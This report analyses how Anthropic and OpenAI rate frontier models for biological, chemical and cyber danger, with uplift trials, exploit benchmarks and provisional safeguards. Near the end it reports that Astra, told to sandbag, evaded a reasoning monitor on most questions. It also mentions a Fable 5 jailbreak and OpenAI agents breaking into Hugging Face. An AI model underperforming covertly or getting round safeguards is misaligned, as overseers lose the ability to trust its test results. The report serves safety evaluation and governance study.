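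OpenAI already has a partial remedy. When it accepts a risk under its legal framework, it records its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It could do the same for restrictions by recording, when it imposes one, what evidence would justify lifting it.

### The elements of a usable rule

The table shows how a developer could combine the better parts of these frameworks. The figures are illustrative.

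| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model reaches the alert level on a test of the bottleneck step, or experts put the chance that it has crossed the threshold above 17% |
| Default | Safeguards named in advance take effect at once and stay on during further study |
| Deadline | The developer completes a stronger test, chosen in advance, within three months |
| Person who decides | A named officer signs the rating, and an outside reviewer can overrule it |
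| Conditions for lowering | The stronger test brings the probability below the cut-off for a given safeguard |

Using two triggers, an alert score and an estimate from experts, guards against both a missed signal and a bad test. The developer can't explain away an alert score after seeing the result, and the experts' estimate covers dangers that the test wasn't designed to detect. The developer should set the score and the cut-off before testing begins.

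Applying safeguards should be the default and should not need approval. Anthropic requires its board and Trust to agree when it relies on competitors' behaviour, and a framework could require similar agreement when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. An officer could apply the safeguards on their own authority, but would need the board's consent and a published reason to release a model without them. People who wanted to release a model without safeguards would have to persuade the board, and could still do so if they had a good case.

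If the deadline passes without a result, the outside reviewer should decide whether to extend the safeguards for a fixed period, and should record the reason. The safeguards shouldn't lapse automatically, because the developer would then gain by working slowly, but they also shouldn't continue indefinitely if someone else caused the delay.

The developer should lower safeguards one at a time. In the worked example, a negative result from the 90% accurate trial would leave about a 3% chance of danger. That is low enough to lift a restriction with a 17% cut-off but too high to remove the narrow weapons filter, whose cut-off was 0.7%. The result would apply only to the model in the trial. A more capable successor would need its own rating, though the trial would still be evidence of how far to trust the proxy.

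## Rating help with biological and chemical weapons

Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a novice could make a biological weapon with a model's help, so developers have to rate their models from written tests, plans on paper and laboratory work with harmless substitutes. Since 2025, this evidence has conflicted. Models answer difficult virology questions far better than virologists do, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it.

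### The provisional rating of Claude Opus 4

Early in 2025, Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below its threshold for help with known weapons, though the model had improved on some biology proxies. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put stricter safeguards on its next, most advanced model before it knew whether that model would need them. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to improve them through use.

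After testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxies, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and it was better at using software tools over many steps. Expert red-teamers got more worrying answers from it, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

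Anthropic also ran a small uplift trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Claude's help was large enough to contribute to the stricter rating, but in groups this small, one or two unusually good participants could change the result.

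Other evidence suggested less danger. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that, by Anthropic's account, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both made mistakes serious enough to stop many people from succeeding in practice. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7. Taken together, the results did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But the policy then in force required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below it, and the results were too mixed to show this.

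The new safeguards included classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse, paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers, and exempted some vetted organisations. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because weights are very large files, these limits give the company time to notice a theft.

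The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The cautious rating of Opus 4 therefore gave no protection in those conversations.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. It appears never to have announced whether it was. Later models were more capable, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold unless it had compelling evidence otherwise. It also said that it may disclose less about whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place, so it may never say whether Opus 4 did.

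In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic still finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold. Yet Anthropic writes in the summary that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have the capability. Anyone who read only the summary would mistake a precaution for an established finding.

### OpenAI's forecast and ChatGPT agent

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI announced precautions for its coming models, which it forecast would reach the High level. It was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks, but built safeguards without waiting for the results. It had already put early versions of these safeguards into o3, which it rated below High, and used the experience to fix faults.

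In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm and described the rating as a precaution.

OpenAI's forecast gave outsiders notice and the company time to test its safeguards on a weaker model. But a forecast about a series of models is weak evidence about any one of them, and OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments relied on assumptions that are hard to test. In December 2025, five months after the ChatGPT agent rating, it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept safeguards against an ability it had not yet shown its models to have.

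### Test scores against experts

Much of the concern comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions, often with images, about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. For each question, the person or model must pick every true statement from a list. Epoch AI notes that the answers are not supposed to be available online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In spring 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026.

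The test's designers tried to measure the practical knowledge that people gain by working in a laboratory. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that introduced the test, told Transformer that o3's score was a shock at first. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" partly because they cannot hold so many separate facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can. The scores are therefore good evidence that models can answer many questions about why experiments fail.

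These test scores are poor evidence about which models are dangerous. Anthropic counts a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average, and all its recent leading models score far above that. Small differences between models don't mean much either. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order.

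Scores on longer tasks can depend on how a model writes. Mythos 5 scored 77% on one of Anthropic's two long virology tasks, which was lower than two earlier models and below the 80% that Anthropic counts as notable. Anthropic found that the model's answers were shorter and left out small steps that earn marks, and concluded that the model had not become less capable. That is probably right, but a developer that discounts low scores should be equally willing to question high ones.

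Anthropic has tested whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening. Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten pathogens and Mythos 5.1 for one. The company plans to drop the test because its scoring may reject designs that could work and accept some that would not.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials come closer to the harm, but their results so far depend heavily on whether people work on paper or in a laboratory.

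| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Up to two days of planning on paper | Notable uplift |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 novices | Biology questions and coding, up to 13 hours each | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 0.79 times as likely to finish (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
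| Anthropic, Mythos 5, chemistry | 10 chemists with PhDs, 7 of them with the model | Planning on paper | Moderate uplift |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, biology | Five teams of three | Planning on paper | Moderate to high uplift by the teams' own account, but critical gaps in every plan |

In the computer-based study, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the study was small, with only ten people answering the question sets and the other 47 each typically completing one longer task.

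The laboratory trial deserves the most weight because it was large, assigned people at random and used graders who did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after seeing the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

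Participants could use several models, including Opus 4 with its classifiers switched off. The trial is therefore the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's provisional rating, but it did not rule out the risk behind that rating. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, the interval for the core tasks is consistent with anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% finishing with it.

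The top of that range, a rise from 6.6% to 17%, would matter a great deal. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI caused a slightly smaller rise, of 10 percentage points, in the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

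The two figures aren't directly comparable. Far fewer people would succeed at making a real biological weapon than at the trial's tasks, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, used a harmless virus and let participants do the tasks separately. The epidemic estimate also relies heavily on expert judgement. But the trial did not exclude an effect of that size, so anyone who cites it as proof that models are safe has to explain why such an effect can be ignored.

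### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

A test question gives the model a clear description of a problem, usually in an expert's words. A novice in a lab has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer, and so misses some of the help the model could give. Even in the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

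The models also often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and the wrong materials for molecular cloning, one of the steps that mattered most, although their instructions for growing cells were usable. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner than the others, but were no more likely to have ordered the right things. An expert might have caught these mistakes.

Laboratory work also requires physical skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

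Finally, a large gain in knowledge may produce only a small gain in finished work. Suppose 50% of novices choose the right approach and 10% of those carry it out, so 5% succeed. If a model raised the first figure to 90% without changing the second, 9% would succeed. Its users would do far better on a written test, but researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a laboratory.

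These explanations suggest that test scores may be a better guide to how much a model helps trained people. The red-teamers who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry got more help from it the more expertise they had. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with an undergraduate science background, so a trial of complete beginners may underestimate how much a model would help the more capable people with that background.

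### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" begins where quick tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. If every dangerous model and 95% of safe ones passed a test, a pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 21%, the figure in the earlier worked example, to about 22%. A failure would be strong evidence of safety, but leading models now rarely fail these tests.

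Slow trials could provide better evidence, but developers release new models while the trials are running. Hong and colleagues started their trial in June 2025 with models such as Opus 4 and o3. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 partway through, and to Anthropic's Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. When the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, which it called its strongest biology model yet.

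Because these trials are slow, they are much more useful for justifying restrictions than for lifting them. If a trial finds that a model gives dangerous help, later models probably do too. A reassuring result applies only to the models tested, and most users may have moved to a newer one by the time a developer could use the result to lift a restriction. Even a clear result for Opus 4 would have had little practical value by 2026.

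A trial can still be useful for judging newer models if it shows where the tested models failed. Evaluators could check in days whether a new model makes the same mistakes in choosing sequences and materials for a harmless cloning task. If it does, the old result is more likely to hold. If not, the old result is much weaker evidence, and a new trial would be worth paying for. Biology would remain in the zone of ambiguity, but developers would have a quick test that their models have not already passed.

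### The higher threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for help in developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2026, Anthropic described it in terms of help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new description is based on whether a model could replace the world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called this a clarification, not a change of substance.

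The wording may have affected Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5 the following month. Anthropic found that the model fell short of the new threshold, but that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds close to the older description. Anthropic could have settled whether the wording mattered by publishing a verdict under both versions.

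The best evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, and two of the other three pairs outperformed all of them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

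Non-specialists would take the top two of six places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the ranking is not very surprising. Every pair also had access to the model, so the exercise could not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'. The two exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between specialists and non-specialists on this task, but they don't show by how much.

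Anthropic decided against the higher rating mainly because Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. It sometimes carried out plans even when it had detected flaws in them. Anthropic could not test whether any of the model's biological designs would work. The decision therefore depends on abilities the model lacks, some of which an expert team might supply. The threshold concerns only whether the model can replace such experts, so a model could fall short of it and still be very useful to them.

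Anthropic recognised this and still extended its protections, with the broad block on biology questions and an access programme for vetted users. It described the risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model. It also warned that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. Adopting cautious safeguards without a cautious rating is better than stretching the evidence to justify them.

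For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same verdict and kept the same extended protections. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. The model almost never invented references, but it sometimes misreported what real papers had found, and only someone who knows the field is likely to catch that mistake.

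Outside reviewers who studied the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short, but objected that the verdict depended on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. This is a serious weakness because, if one qualified expert in five would have given the top rating, a panel of nine would have a 13% chance of including none of them, and a panel of three a 51% chance. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for not reporting any independent assessment of biological and chemical risk, although it had arranged outside testing in other fields.

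Their other criticism was that Anthropic may not have drawn out the model's full ability. On a task about designing RNA sequences, they estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Mythos 5.1 did improve when given more time, a larger budget and examples of earlier attempts. But a higher score would probably not have changed the verdict, because the model already outscored more than 90% of the human participants on part of the task, and Anthropic treats the test as an early indicator that cannot establish the capability.

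Anthropic itself disclosed a more important elicitation problem. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic suspects that this version had worse scientific judgement than the final one. Poor judgement was one of the main reasons for the verdict, so testing the earlier version may have made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final version and lowered its confidence only modestly. It would have been better to repeat part of the expert testing on the final version.

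### What sceptics and worriers can point to

The historical record supports the sceptics. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, so many people already have relevant skills, but almost none of them want to carry out an attack.

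This is a good argument about how much harm safeguards would prevent, since fewer dangerous users means fewer attacks to stop, but it doesn't affect whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It is also only somewhat reassuring when one person could cause the harm, because a model available to hundreds of millions of people may reach someone who has the motive and previously lacked the skill.

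The best argument for worrying is that the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores on its index of biological capabilities have risen clearly across generations of models, even with refusals counted against them. The index combines several benchmarks, so it can't show that laboratory uplift has risen too. But nobody has shown that uplift stayed the same as models improved, and a null result from 2025 becomes weaker evidence with each new generation.

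They also point out that making a weapon is only part of an attack. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo produced the nerve agent sarin but released it ineffectively on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people when it might have killed hundreds or more. Most tests focus on laboratory work, but the experts who tried Mythos 5.1 found it very strong at logistics and planning. A developer that finds little laboratory uplift could therefore still miss another way its model makes attacks worse.

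Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provides some evidence that people try to misuse AI models in biology. It lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An attempt shows that a user had a motive, or at least ignored the rules, but it does not show that the model would have made the difference between failure and success.

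The evidence justifies cheap, narrow filters on weapons questions. The case for blocking most biology questions is much less clear, because it depends on how much models help people who already have some training. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about such people than about novices, and gave the example of a disgruntled virologist a few years out of a PhD. The next large laboratory trial should recruit participants with graduate training, give them current models and use harmless tasks that most of them would fail without help.

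## Rating the ability to carry out cyberattacks

An evaluator can test a model's hacking ability on real software running on a spare machine, so a developer can base a cyber rating on something close to an end-to-end demonstration. OpenAI at first relied on puzzle scores and simulated networks, but by September 2026 it had working attacks on a current web browser as evidence.

### From security puzzles to the first High rating

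GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised in programming, solved 76% in November. OpenAI still rated the newer model below its High threshold for cyber, though it expected models to cross that threshold soon. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, announced that the company was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High. This didn't commit OpenAI to a rating, and eight days later its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High as well.

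OpenAI was right not to raise the rating based on puzzle scores alone. The puzzles test skills separately, along solution paths planned by a designer. To be rated High, a model must remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past incidents of severe harm and found that each had required three skills. OpenAI paired each skill with a test and an alert level, called a canary threshold.

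| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level puzzles | About the same | About the same | Isolated tasks with scripted routes |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | Web applications only |
| Attacks from start to finish | Cyber range of 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% | Weaker defences and less clutter than a real network |

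OpenAI considers passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Earlier models had missed at least one alert level, and OpenAI judged that they fell short of High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out and applied the safeguards without "definitive evidence" that the model had the capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, omitted this qualification when he wrote on X that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

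The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex differed from its predecessor was mixed. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, but the two models differed by only about three runs in 102 on the consistency test, which could easily be chance. The range result is a better reason for the change in rating, but a model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would pass more often than not. This rule suits an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability, because an attacker can also keep trying, but passing is weak evidence of consistency.

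Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test, also gave evidence against the High rating. It found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to the two previous models, and the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular described the rating as a conservative posture. The rating may have been a false positive, but it placed few restrictions on users. Logged-in users kept access to the model's cyber abilities by default, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. Because the safeguards were so light, even a modest chance of danger justified the rating.

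### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model is Critical for cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
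- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The Reuters report *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (Claims Journal, 2026) implies that a model must show the ability both to develop zero-day exploits and to carry out complete attacks, but under OpenAI's text either is enough. The difference matters because OpenAI published much better evidence about zero-day exploits than about complete attacks.

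OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides building an exploit into 16 graded steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Each model tested gets a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it. In May 2026, eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but only GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice, and for only one flaw.

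Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench four months later, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to gain control. Astra could attack the old software, but the test was meant to measure whether it could work out an exploit for the given flaw.

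OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Astra's fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure contamination, because the new flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ. On the original set, a flaw earned full marks if one attempt in five succeeded, so a model that succeeds half the time would still get full marks on about 97% of the flaws. Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 11.5%. The new set is more useful for comparing the two models. Astra scored 1.3 times as much as Sol on the old flaws and 3.4 times as much on the new ones. While working on the new flaws, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

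OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests on real targets. Its security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. If the experts hadn't checked the browser, OpenAI would have reported a successful attack on a weakened copy as a success against the public version. In the operating-system test, Astra took less than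 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

### How well the evidence fits the definition

Astra clearly met most of the condition on zero-day exploits. It found unknown flaws and built working exploits without expert guidance. Whether it met the requirement for "many" hardened systems is uncertain, because OpenAI describes full success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI has withheld the names of the two products while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well defended the products were.

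Other tests covered more targets but were less realistic or had weaker defences.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench, 22 programs, nearly all with zero-days | 1 | 10 | OpenAI doesn't rely on these programs alone for security |
| FrontierCyber, 226 tasks on real software and hardware | 34 | 86 | Neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks |
| CyScenarioBench, 10 multi-stage attacks | 6 | 9 | Simulated operations |

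Irregular ran the last two tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports successful attacks on a widely used database and a current mobile device, but none on fully hardened targets. Irregular turned off the sandbox in its browser test, so Astra's exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary browser. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's result, but OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of assistants and more than a day to work, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Success under the more generous conditions shows that the ability exists, even if Astra fails under other conditions.

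Irregular's hardest category also has too few tasks to show that Astra can't do tasks of that difficulty. Astra failed all seven, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 35% at 95% confidence. The difficulty labels are predictions, and Astra's results don't match them. It solved 39% of the Hard tasks but only 30% of the Medium ones.

The results justify the verdict "shown" for zero-day exploits. The remaining doubt is about the number of targets, and nothing suggests that Astra lacks a necessary skill. For novel attacks on hardened targets, "not ruled out" is the better verdict. Astra solved nine of ten simulated operations, which is strong evidence of planning and persistence, but no published test had it invent and complete a whole attack on a defended organisation.

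A working exploit is also more reliable evidence than a low test score, because a model cannot produce one by underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those Sol failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. Low scores are therefore becoming weaker evidence that models like Astra are safe, but a demonstrated attack is still as strong a sign of capability as before.

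### What the provisional rating bought and cost

OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days before finding that it was. During that time, the company moved tests into isolated environments, restricted network access, encrypted the model's weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. If OpenAI had waited for the finding before adding these controls, a Critical model would have spent those 25 days under weaker ones, at a company whose agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. The controls also made the remaining tests safer.

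Because of the rating, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements and delayed parts of its development and release. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller training experiments. The two-week pause in training was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not the rating. The delay to OpenAI's largest training run, which restarted on 28 August, is harder to attribute because both the rating and the incident led to tighter requirements.

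OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If Astra had been below the threshold, the provisional rating would have disrupted work for a few weeks. That is a small burden compared with Anthropic's provisional rating of Opus 4 in biology, which the company has apparently never resolved. The difference comes mainly from the tests. The two expert-led demonstrations took about 53 hours of running time, while the large laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks and still left the question open.

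A provisional cyber rating can therefore have a short deadline. OpenAI did not announce one or say what result would have cleared Astra. It didn't need to in the end, but a developer whose model fails the expert-led tests will have to decide how many failures are enough to clear it.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 and acted without a provisional stage. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could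 find and fix flaws first.

The announcement justifies this by what the model had already done and doesn't refer to a capability threshold. The evidence was good because the software's makers could check it. Anthropic had already reported the flaws that the announcement describes in detail, and the makers had fixed them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of each report, so outsiders can later confirm that it had the details in April.

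On ExploitBench, under the standard set-up, Mythos Preview gained full control for 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for none. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities, arguing that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, scored about as well on a range of other cyber benchmarks. A rating based on those benchmarks would have missed the difference that mattered most for attacks on hardened software.

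Restricting access was also a good choice. A complete ban would have kept the model from defenders, while a general release would have given it to attackers just as early. Anthropic loosened the restriction as safeguards improved, and in October 2026 it opened three tiers of access to qualified security professionals. SecureBio calls the April release an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

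### The US restriction of Fable 5

Two months later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, its public model, or the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. SecureBio says the government reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

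The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons for it comes from the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) by Anthropic, which had the most to lose. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

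This dispute was about safeguards. Anthropic did not deny that the underlying model was dangerous without them, and had built strong safeguards for that reason. Nobody had defined how badly a safeguard must fail before a model should be taken off the market. Anthropic argued that if everyone had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

If every leading model has narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic says, finding one doesn't show that a model is unusually dangerous. Officials could still reasonably treat it as a precursor of a broad jailbreak, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find a universal one eventually. That is a reason to test further, and for cyberattacks the test could be quick. Evaluators could have applied the jailbreak to new, difficult flaws and checked whether Fable then solved tasks that only a model without safeguards could solve. If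 it did, the safeguards had failed in a way that mattered. If it managed only what older public models can do, the case for a recall would have been weak. The government may have had such evidence, but it has not published any.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and access began to return the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the length as two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives it as roughly three. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. In the explanation quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the department referred to its evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models but did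 not say what had changed. SecureBio notes that the department kept the right to impose the controls again.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives an attacker more than is already widely available, or greatly reduces the skill, time or money needed for a harmful task. This is a sensible way to decide whether one jailbreak adds danger, but it would be a poor way to rate models because what is widely available keeps changing. A developer shouldn't be the only judge of jailbreaks in its own product, so the scale will be much more useful if outside evaluators apply it.

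### What a successful attack in the laboratory leaves out

Most of these tests lack active defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes a simulated company network in which AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

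Results on Irregular's shorter challenges suggest that this omission matters. The February figures cover only some of Irregular's challenges, so the comparison with later models is approximate.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |

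Models became much better at breaking in but no better at staying hidden. An intruder with a 52% chance of getting past each of three independent defences would succeed against only 14% of targets. That is much more reassuring for a particular bank than for a government, because an attacker willing to settle for any target could try ten and have a 78% chance of getting into at least one.

Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol, so attackers could afford more attempts. But scale also helps defenders in some ways, because an exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of it and releases a fix. OpenAI's examples of catastrophe include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage. Taking over one computer is essential to such attacks, but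 an attacker would also have to spread, persist and do damage before anyone responded.

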